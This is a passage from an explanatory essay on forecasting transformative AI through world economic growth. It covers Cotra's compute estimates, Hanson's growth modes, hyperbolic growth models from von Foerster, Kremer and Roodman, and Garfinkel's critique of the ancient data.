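Forecasters face the same difficulty, because they cannot estimate the cost of building something without some idea of what it is. Cotra therefore narrowed the question to when a developer could afford to train one "transformative model", whose copies would together produce the acceleration. She used the virtual remote worker only as a reference point, since a transformative model could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps in others.

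This choice determines much of the calculation. Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations a second. She divided this by ten because the model would not have to do everything a brain does, then multiplied by roughly a hundred because human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. This gave a model that performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times her figure for the brain.

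Cotra then had to estimate how much training the model would need, which depends on the abilities it must learn. She thought a single model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy on its own. How much training this requires depends on what she called the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon might be a few minutes or less for a model that answers customer service calls, and months or years for one that can master an unfamiliar field.

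According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's central estimate is that training the model takes around 10³² operations if a horizon of up to about 17 minutes is enough. If the horizon has to be somewhere between twelve days and thirty years, the estimate rises to around 10³⁷, or 100,000 times as much. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on the kind of AI, even though her definition does not specify one.

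Cotra dealt with other kinds of AI outside the calculation, as reasons why her date might be wrong. Several specialised models, perhaps combined with conventional programming, might transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it. This is where the neutral definition helps. If T₁ is the date of a single transformative model and T₂, T₃ and so on are the dates by other paths, then transformative AI arrives at

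T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, …) ≤ T₁

A sound estimate of the date for one path is therefore also a latest date for the event as a whole. Epoch AI called Cotra's approach a "soft upper bound" for a similar reason. The bound is soft because T₁, the date for her path, could be later than she estimated. Developers might be able to afford the computation but lack the data or training environments.

Later writers have mostly kept the mechanism and dropped the growth rate. A later Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI progress used Cotra's framework to forecast AGI, which it defined as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists her work among predictions of AGI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also treats her central estimate as an AGI date, and judges that the 2050s no longer seem plausible because AGI will probably come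 sooner. That judgment is about AI's abilities. It might also be right about growth, but only if AI with those abilities would accelerate the economy tenfold.

The definition is much more neutral about the kind of AI than the forecasts are. Its neutrality still helps forecasters, because people with different expectations can forecast the same event. Someone who expects Drexler's many services and someone who expects a single general model need different calculations, but they can compare the dates they predict. If developers succeed with a design that neither foresaw, both will have to redo their calculations, but they can keep the definition.

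## Economic history as a series of faster growth modes

The historical record can support a growth criterion only if past revolutions appear in it as changes in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of output into a few long periods, or growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He used the pattern to estimate when another mode might begin and how fast output would grow during it.

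Hanson revised the paper several times, and the detailed figures below are from the May 2000 web version. The December 2000 version fits the same two kinds of curve, but its forecast is faster and more cautiously worded.

### Two million years in 54 numbers

Most of Hanson's 54 estimates come from Brad DeLong. In a paper reprinted by Equitable Growth, DeLong multiplied population estimates by estimates of average income, on the largely Malthusian view that extra output mostly fed more people rather than making them richer. Hanson expressed the result as the number of people the world's output could have supported at subsistence level.

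DeLong's series also includes a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four for better products since 1800, according to a draft quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. That factor accounts for two of the doublings since then.

Hanson substituted two newer estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE: about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The population had reached about four million by 10,000 BCE, which is 8.6 doublings from the first estimate, or one every 230,000 years. The growth rate of the whole hunting era therefore depends largely on three rough population figures.

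### Adding the modes together

Hanson first treated world output as a sum of terms that each grow at a constant rate. In such a sum, a small but faster-growing term eventually overtakes a large, slow-growing one. He needed four terms for a good fit, but only three when he then tried a more flexible way of combining them.

| Mode | Doubling time (four terms) | Largest term from | Doubling time (three terms) | Largest term from | Doublings of output (three terms) |
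|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

The average error is 1.8% with four terms and 1.7% with three. The best-fitting simple hyperbola, a single curve that keeps accelerating, has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

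That comparison favors the growth modes because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. A curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits the data more closely, whether or not it describes the real process. Hanson also ran a more demanding test, fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what followed. The four-term model forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-term model forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the arrival of industry to 2060. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

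### Sharp and gradual transitions

The mode with a 58-year doubling time puzzled Hanson, since it corresponded to no obvious way of making a living. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too abruptly. He therefore replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination, a formula that economists use to describe how easily one thing can take the place of another:

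output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a determines how sharp the transition is. When a is 1, the formula is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, output equals the larger of x and y, so growth jumps to the new rate when y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, growth shifts slowly from the old rate to the new one.

The growth rate of the total makes this easier to see. It is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is

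w = yᵃ ÷ (xᵃ + yᵃ)

Suppose we count a transition as lasting while w rises from 10% to 90%. The ratio yᵃ/xᵃ then has to rise 81-fold, which takes

ln 81 ÷ (a × the difference between the two growth rates)

Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which gives a transition of about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings at farming's pace. For industry he estimates *a* at 0.094, which gives about 430 years, or 68 doublings at industry's pace. With a plain sum, the industrial transition would have taken only 40 years.

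Hanson read values above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaces the old one, and values below 1 as a sign that the two complement each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry gave farmers better technology.

Hanson preferred the three-term model, but it gives faster growth than the world economy has had. It has the economy still accelerating, without any new revolution, towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year. At the crossover in 2020, when the two modes have equal weight, the formula gives growth of about 5.7% a year, and slightly more after that. The world economy actually grew by 3.5% in 2025, and DeLong's adjustment for better products would add only perhaps 0.7 points. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* similarly objected that a model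 heading for 12% growth cannot easily explain the slowdown since about 1960. The four-term model, with industry growing at 4.7% a year, also gives growth that is too high, but by less.

### A new mode inside the old economy

In either model, a new mode exists long before it visibly affects the total. For example, a farming economy of 1,000 units might double every 900 years, while a new sector within it starts at one unit and doubles every 15 years.

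| Year | Old sector | New sector | New sector's share | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 75 | 1,059 | 32 | 2.9% | 0.21% |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 48% | 2.3% |
| 225 | 1,189 | 32,768 | 96% | 4.6% |

The new sector grows by 4.7% a year throughout, but the growth rate of total output rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point over the first 75 years. That change is too small to distinguish from noise in any historical series.

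Hanson looked for such a sector in the past and found a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. He thought the match suggested "only weakly" that networks of specialists sharing knowledge made the industrial mode different.

Rapid growth in a small sector is poor evidence by itself of a new growth mode, because most such sectors slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. A future leading sector may also look ordinary at first. Industry was not growing especially fast in 1400, as Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, the contest essay behind the LessWrong discussion, points out.

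Taken literally, the sum also leads to absurdities. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objected that it implies every later revolution had already begun among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but was too small to measure. The industrial term becomes absurd after going back only a few centuries. If it amounted to a few billion subsistence incomes in 1903, halving it every 15 years going back in time takes it below a single income by the early fifteenth century.

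Hanson gave a more plausible account, in which a new mode cannot begin until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. His 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* describes each mode as starting when the previous one reaches "a certain enabling scale". He did not derive that scale from anything, so the idea explains why industry did not begin in 5000 BCE, but we cannot use it to identify the next threshold.

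### Forecasting the next mode

To forecast, Hanson assumed that every transition draws two numbers from distributions that stay the same throughout history: how much faster the new mode is, and how many times output doubles before the next mode arrives. Past values then serve as samples of future ones. Because he had so few, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, some 16 times in all. With the three-term model, the calculation goes as follows:

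1. Compare successive doubling times. Hunting was about 150 times as fast as brain growth, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming.
2. Divide industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these. The next mode would double output every 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.
3. Count how often output doubled in each earlier mode: 8.9 times for hunting and 7.6 for farming, with the 16 doublings of brain size as a third sample.
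4. Find the year in which industry has produced as many doublings. The answers are 1996, 1976 and 2072.

Other reasonable choices give very different results. If we count only the industrial term's own doublings after it becomes the largest term, the dates move to 2067, 2075 and 2120. The four-term model gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, and its doubling times range from less than three weeks to four years, the last of which would be too slow to count as explosive growth.

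Three of those ten dates have passed without a new mode. Hanson's forecasts also shifted as he changed the data and the method. In a June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the new mode to have a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2004, in a passage Marginal Revolution quotes in *The history of life, on a postcard?*, he expected a doubling time between seven and sixteen days and expected the new mode to arrive within about seventy years.

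Robin Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, applied speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to an economy that doubled every 15 years, and said it would soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times fit the six-year doubling time that he believed industry was still approaching.

Hanson called the implications fantastic, but he thought forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. In the May 2000 version he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century. By December he had changed this to "could see", as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. The abstract of the later version describes the pattern as only "weakly" suggesting a new mode. When his 2008 article appeared with a confident opening,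 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his last draft had been more modest.

### What two transitions can support

Leaving aside brains, which are not an economy, the forecast rests on two transitions. The Metaculus essay tries to state how much anyone can infer from so few. Its author takes the doublings in the hunting and farming modes, 8.9 and 7.5, adds the ten or so that industry has already completed, and assumes that the number of doublings in a mode follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. For a transition within the next d doublings, these assumptions reduce to

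P = 1 − (26.4 ÷ (26.4 + d))²

where 26.4 is the sum of the three counts. The result is 14% for the next two doublings and 29% for the next five, which would take about a century at one doubling every 20 years. The author also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional very long modes. With that assumption, the chance within five doublings falls to about 10%. The historical data are identical in both cases, and nothing in them tells us which distribution to use.

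The size of the jumps is uncertain too. According to the essay, the hunting mode might have begun around 200,000 BCE rather than two million years ago, with a doubling time nearer 10,000 years. Growth under farming would then have been about eleven times as fast as under hunting, rather than 250 times.

Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, saw no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but considered Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. His own argument did not depend on that forecast. If growth has been steady before and then jumped, a long steady period is only weak evidence against another jump. This weakens the common argument that, because growth has been steady for so long, anyone who expects transformative AI this century must meet a very high standard of proof.

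Growth modes also let economists measure a "revolution" by how much growth sped up, without first settling why it did. This is useful because, as Hanson conceded in 2008, nobody knows precisely how or why the industrial revolution arose. His speedup factors are much larger than the tenfold rise in Cotra's definition because he compared whole modes, not growth rates a few centuries apart. A new mode of the kind he described would easily pass a threshold of 30% growth a year, but reaching that threshold might be only an early stage of the transition.

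### Why the next mode might be AI

Nothing in the series of growth rates points to AI. The extrapolation would give the same result if computers had never been built, so writers who connect the series to AI need a separate argument. For instance, Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) begins with the stone, agricultural and industrial ages, then proposes AI as the best candidate for a technology that could start a fourth.

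Hanson argued in 2008 that an improvement confined to farming, energy or transport could not multiply growth, because each is a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of US output. But wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect almost everything. He thought the most likely way to build such a machine within a century was to scan and emulate human brains. Cotra's definition of transformative AI excludes growth from uploaded human minds, so Hanson's forecast could come true in the way he considered most likely without meeting her definition.

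The Metaculus essay gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition happens in the next hundred years or so, because no other foreseeable technology seemed able to cause one. Multiplying this by the 29% chance of a transition within five doublings gives about a 19% chance of one caused by AI. The 29% comes from the historical record, but the 65% is a judgment about technology, which progress in AI could change without changing Hanson's data.

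## Models in which growth speeds up as the economy grows

Hanson's growth modes describe history as a few jumps between constant growth rates. Other researchers fit a single curve to the same history and make the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, so that growth speeds up continuously. Unlike Hanson's extrapolation, their models give forecasters a mechanism that AI could plausibly take part in.

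### One equation for twelve thousand years

In its simplest form the model is

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

where Y is world output, dY/dt is its increase per year, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the number that everyone argues about. Dividing both sides by Y gives

growth rate = s·Y^B

If B is 0, output grows exponentially at rate s. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

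To see where this leads, follow the quantity Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule,

d(Y^(−B))/dt = −B·Y^(−B−1)·dY/dt = −B·s

The right-hand side is constant, so for any B above 0, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line and must reach zero on some date, t*. It can be zero only if Y is infinite. Before that date,

Y^(−B) = s·B·(t* − t)

and putting this into the formula for the growth rate makes s cancel:

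growth rate = 1 ÷ (B·(t* − t))

This is hyperbolic growth. The growth rate depends only on B and on how many years remain until t*, and it doubles each time that number halves. With Roodman's B of 0.55 and a t* of 2047, the curve gives these rates:

| Year | Years left | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 7,046 | 0.026% |
| 1400 | 647 | 0.28% |
| 1820 | 227 | 0.8% |
| 1950 | 97 | 1.9% |
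| 2019 | 28 | 6.5% |
| 2037 | 10 | 18% |
| 2041 | 6 | 30% |
| 2046 | 1 | 182% |

The first two rows are close to the 0.03% and 0.3% that Davidson found in the data for those dates. The 6.5% for 2019 is roughly twice the true figure, so the curve was already overestimating growth before its forecast began.

Each doubling of output on this curve takes 68% as long as the one before. Starting in 2019, the first four take 8.9, 6.1, 4.1 and 2.8 years, after which output is sixteen times its 2019 level and growing 30% a year. The curve fits infinitely many doublings into 28 years.

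### From von Foerster to Kremer

Heinz von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published this equation in *Science* in 1960, with population in place of output. If two villages each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year, so exponential growth requires no contact between people. Von Foerster's group pointed out that people do affect one another. They compete for land and food, which slows growth, and they copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. Either way, population size should influence the growth rate.

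"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the number of people would become infinite on the date in its title. The choice of Friday the 13th suggests the date was a joke. That date has now passed, and the forecast had been failing for decades. According to Roodman's Open Philanthropy post, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

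Von Foerster's group were engineers and had no economic theory behind the curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. His simplest version has four steps:

1. Output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1. Land is fixed, so with the same technology, more people means less income for each.
2. Population rises when average income is above a certain level and falls when it is below. This is Thomas Malthus's assumption, and it means that better technology ends up supporting more people at the same income. Population then grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.
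3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use what anyone invents. Technology therefore grows at a rate of g·p, where g is the average person's inventiveness.
4. Combining the second and third steps, population grows at a rate of g·p ÷ (1 − α).

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1. This does not imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones, because a country can use technology that people elsewhere invented. Kremer gives Belgium as an example of a country that is rich for this reason.

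Some evidence supports the Malthusian step specifically. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology brought more people but no lasting rise in income.

Kremer tested the whole model on population estimates going back a million years. In his main regression, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and predicted growth at zero population was about zero, as the theory requires. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the sample and the weights.

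His other test hardly uses the ancient figures. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. The regions with more land started with more people, so if more people produce more ideas, those regions should have been further ahead when Europeans renewed contact around 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
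| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

According to Kremer, technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmania had neither boomerangs nor polished stone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If land area made no difference, the four regions that still had people would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

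Five regions are a small sample, though, and they differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's equation also gets the population densities wrong. When he fitted it to the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

### How the feedback loop broke

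Davidson summarises the mechanism as an ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop depends on a property of ideas that economists call non-rivalry. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once, even though two of them cannot use the same plough.

In an example from Roodman's post, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount the economy was producing. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it is like building a second copy of the economy, and doubling technology as well doubles output again. The table extends his example by one generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

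| Generation | Amount of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without new technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. With it, output multiplies by 4, then 9, then 49.

The link from output to population proved the weakest. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. More output now made people richer instead of increasing their number. Kremer's fuller model had allowed for this. In it, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes creep upwards until they are high enough that parents choose smaller families.

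How much difference this makes depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Roodman's paper has an illustrative economy in which

Y = A × K^0.3 × H^0.3 × P^0.3

where K is capital, H is skills and P is population. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, which raises technology each year by an amount proportional to A^φ × Y. A negative φ means that progress gets more expensive as technology advances. Adapting other economists' figures for the United States from 1930 to 2015, Roodman puts φ at about −3, so that a given research budget adds only an eighth as much to A after A has doubled.

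If capital, skills and population all rise in proportion to output, then, leaving out constants, Y = A × Y^0.9, which gives Y = A^10. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(φ−1) × A^10, or A^(φ+9), so growth speeds up as long as φ is above −9. If population is fixed while capital and skills still rise in proportion to output, Y = A × Y^0.6, so Y = A^2.5. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(φ+1.5), and growth speeds up only if φ is above −1.5.

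The estimate of −3 lies between the two thresholds. In this economy, growth accelerates if population responds to output and slows down if it doesn't, even if ideas are equally hard to find in both cases. The exponents are illustrative, but Davidson reached the same conclusion from a range of growth models, and thinks the demographic transition explains the end of acceleration better than diminishing returns do.

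Growth did not slow immediately, because population kept rising for other reasons and the number of researchers rose even faster. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that human population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century. If so, income growth should slow as population growth does. The US record does not fit this prediction well. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while average income kept growing at about 1.7% a year.

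Steady growth is harder to explain. In the equation at the start of this section, it requires B to be exactly 0, and any other value makes growth either explode or fade. Robert Solow's standard model avoids this problem by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. When Roodman let every input depend on output, constant growth almost never occurred.

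### How AI could restore it

Davidson considers a company announcing robots that can do anything a human worker can do, more cheaply. A richer economy can build more robots even though it does not produce more children, so the total of human and robot labour would again increase with output. New ideas would raise output, higher output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. In the illustrative economy above, the threshold for acceleration would move back from −1.5 to −9.

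This is the main theoretical link between AI and world output, and it explains why so many forecasts focus on AI that can replace workers, including researchers. AI that only made existing workers more productive would be another improvement in technology, but higher output would still not lead to more labour.

AI could also run the feedback loop faster than people ever did. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* observes that a population cannot double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in how many children people have. Output growing 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years. The human population could not grow that fast even if every family wanted more children, but the production of computer chips might.

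Davidson mentions artificial wombs and emulations of human brains as other technologies that could have the same effect. In theory, growth would accelerate if labour could again increase with output, whatever technology made that possible. Even with capable robots, tasks that AI cannot do might hold growth back. Davidson puts the chance that such robots would lead to growth above 30% at more than one in three, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2100 at more than 30%. Together, these estimates put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%.

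### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. These do more than scatter the data around a trend, because a shock changes everything that follows. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, it also delays whatever people would have built with wheels. Kremer's statistical method did not allow for this, so Roodman borrowed a type of equation that financial economists use for randomly moving prices. Informally, his version is

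growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

where δ covers steady losses such as machines wearing out. He fitted it to 36 estimates of world output, the first two of them 5,000 years apart and the last two nine.

Roodman then used the fitted model to generate thousands of alternative histories, all starting from actual output in 10,000 BCE. In one of them output explodes before 3000 BCE, and in some it has still not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, so the model fits the twelve thousand years well.

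Starting from 2019, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite, though he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year, and got a median of 2043 and an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

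Roodman also looked for places where the model fails. He fitted it only to the data up to a given date, simulated the years to the next data point, and checked where actual output fell among the simulations. He counts a result near the top or bottom as a surprise. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included earlier industrial growth. If the model were correct, three given dates would all fall above the 90th percentile about one time in a thousand. The four data points since 1990 all fell at low percentiles, because growth had been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

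The broken feedback loop would lead us to expect slow growth since 1990, so it is only weak evidence against the model as a description of earlier centuries. The nineteenth-century results are more damaging because they suggest, closer to Hanson's view, that the industrial revolution was a real break rather than a fast stretch of a smooth curve.

### Reading an impossible forecast

Output cannot become infinite, so some assumption in the model must fail before 2047. Roodman considers several possibilities, the simplest being that the future will not resemble the past. Another is that his equations treat innovation as a continuous flow that reaches everyone instantly, while real inventions take years to spread. With delays, output becomes extremely large but stays finite, as in the table of generations above.

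Roodman also tried adding natural resources that economic activity uses up. In that simulation, output surges, then resources collapse and output collapses with them. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, because the simulated people keep depleting resources at the same rate even as the economy collapses. But it shows that a model can reproduce the past acceleration of growth without predicting endless growth.

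He concludes that the infinity is a sign of instability. An economy whose growth rate depends on its own size tends to move away from steady growth, upwards or downwards, and he takes the model as evidence that a wide range of futures is possible, including collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, if there is one.

Davidson answers the objection about infinity by saying that every model applies only within limits. That is fair, but it leaves open where the limits are. Forecasters who use the growth criterion need the model to hold only until growth reaches 30%, which on the simple curve happens when output is about sixteen times its 2019 level. Fitting a curve to past output cannot show whether energy, materials or the speed at which people can reorganise their lives would stop growth before then.

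The dates at which these models reach infinity are unreliable. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 in Hanson's paper, 2026 in von Foerster's and 2047 in Roodman's. AI Impacts found similar instability within one set of figures. Extrapolating from growth between 1 and 500 CE gave an explosion some time between 1700 and 2000, while extrapolating from growth between 500 and 1000 gave one around 2100.

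### How researchers estimate ancient output

Estimates of ancient output are only as good as the population and income figures behind them, and both are rough.

Kremer and Roodman take their population figures mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The atlas's figures after 200 BCE draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and its earlier figures draw on archaeology and anthropology. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman use Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates, which multiply the inhabited area by a guess at population density. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey multiplied 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre to get about one million people.

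Such calculations are easy to get wrong. Hanson used a figure of half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked its source and found that the area and population density stated there multiply to 9.65 million.

For income, Roodman uses Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and assumes bare subsistence for 10,000 BCE. Between those dates, he assumes income rose and fell with population. This makes average income drop slightly after the Black Death, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the survivors in Europe became better off.

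DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures to estimate early incomes, based on the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In these estimates, income rose substantially between the years 1 and 1000 and then only slightly by 1500. Maddison later published estimates for some of the same dates, in which income fell a little by 1000 and then rose by a quarter between 1000 and 1500.

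Researchers who compare several of these series may think they have more evidence than they do. The population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also takes its population data from Kremer. DeLong warned, in the version Equitable Growth reprinted, that agreement among the estimates does not make them correct. In one widely used database, the uncertainty in world population is ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman's fit gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

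### Garfinkel's objection

The researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks these figures are too weak to support the theory. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines what he calls the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, which holds that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. The better-grounded series were, if anything, slightly at odds with the hypothesis.

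Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off transition fits at least as well. He also doubts the mechanism, because farming societies grew partly by clearing more land and spreading existing crops and animals, neither of which requires many new ideas.

A small calculation with Kremer's population figures shows how fragile the ancient evidence is. Kremer estimates that there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Suppose the true number in the year 1 was 50% higher, which is well within the stated uncertainty.

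| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

With the first figure, growth speeds up between the two periods. With the second, it slows down.

Paul Christiano made the same point about an error of this size in a comment on Garfinkel's summary, and provisionally agreed that the data from 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he did not think this favoured a series of jumps. He argued that the remaining data show faster growth over very long periods and faster growth since 1500, where the figures are better, and that both fit continuous acceleration. He thought a model with three separate constant rates fits the data since 1500 very poorly, even though it has more adjustable parameters. He suspected that people believe in distinct revolutions mainly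 because historians tell the story that way, which he considered hardly better evidence than the population figures Garfinkel rejects. He conceded that the case for continuous acceleration would be weaker if growth before farming had been zero rather than slow.

Garfinkel replied that the post-1500 data cannot settle the matter, since a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like gradual acceleration. This seems right, because the industrial revolution is a single event that could be either the latest part of a long acceleration or a one-time jump in the growth rate.

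Roodman objected to how Garfinkel had framed the hypothesis. If the growth rate is strictly proportional to size, B equals 1, but output reaches infinity on a finite date for any B above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is only about 0.5. Rejecting Kremer's value of 1 therefore does not rule out acceleration. However, Garfinkel had also run a regression on the population data up to 1700 and found an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, so those data alone do not rule out plain exponential growth.

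The size of B also matters more to a forecaster than Roodman's reply suggests. By the formula for hyperbolic growth, the time it takes for the growth rate to rise from 3% to 30% is

(1 ÷ B) × (1 ÷ 0.03 − 1 ÷ 0.30) = 30 ÷ B years

Projected output becomes infinite after 30 years if B is 1, about 55 years if it is 0.55, and 150 years if it is 0.2. Only the first two values would produce explosive growth this century. Even with Roodman's own B, starting from the world's actual growth rate in 2019 moves the date at which output becomes infinite from about 2041 to the 2070s.

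Roodman accepted that growth may have come in bursts, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the bursts are over. But he pointed out that a history of bursts also allows for another one, as Hanson's forecast illustrates. Christiano similarly thought that the evidence supports "maybe, maybe not" on either view, and that this is already very different from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

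### If the ancient record is discarded

If Garfinkel is right and we ignore every figure from before 1500, we would have to drop the estimate of 0.55 for B and the explosion date of 2047. Davidson's sequence of tenfold rises, from 0.03% to 0.3% to 3%, would lose its first step and most of the evidence for its second. Growth of 30% would no longer look like the next point on an old trend, and only the industrial revolution would support the choice of a factor of ten.

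The theoretical argument about AI still holds in this case. Karnofsky considered the case on Cold Takes and concluded that his claims would still look about right, though with somewhat weaker support. Mainstream growth models imply that fully automating both research and production would lead to explosive growth, and this result doesn't depend on what happened in 5000 BCE. Davidson takes models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, assumes that machines can replace workers much more easily than they do now, and gets the same result. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions also mostly holds, since it depends on land areas and on what Europeans found around 1500.

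More seriously, without the ancient record, Davidson can no longer say that AI would restore a process that had already accelerated growth for thousands of years. No long stretch of data would show the feedback loop at work, and the forecast would depend much more on whether machines can replace people across the economy.

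## When more capable AI would raise the growth rate

Growth in world output can measure how transformative AI is only if AI capable of transforming the world would also make output grow much faster. That depends on how well machines can replace workers and how much the tasks machines cannot do limit the rest of the economy.

### Workers that can be built

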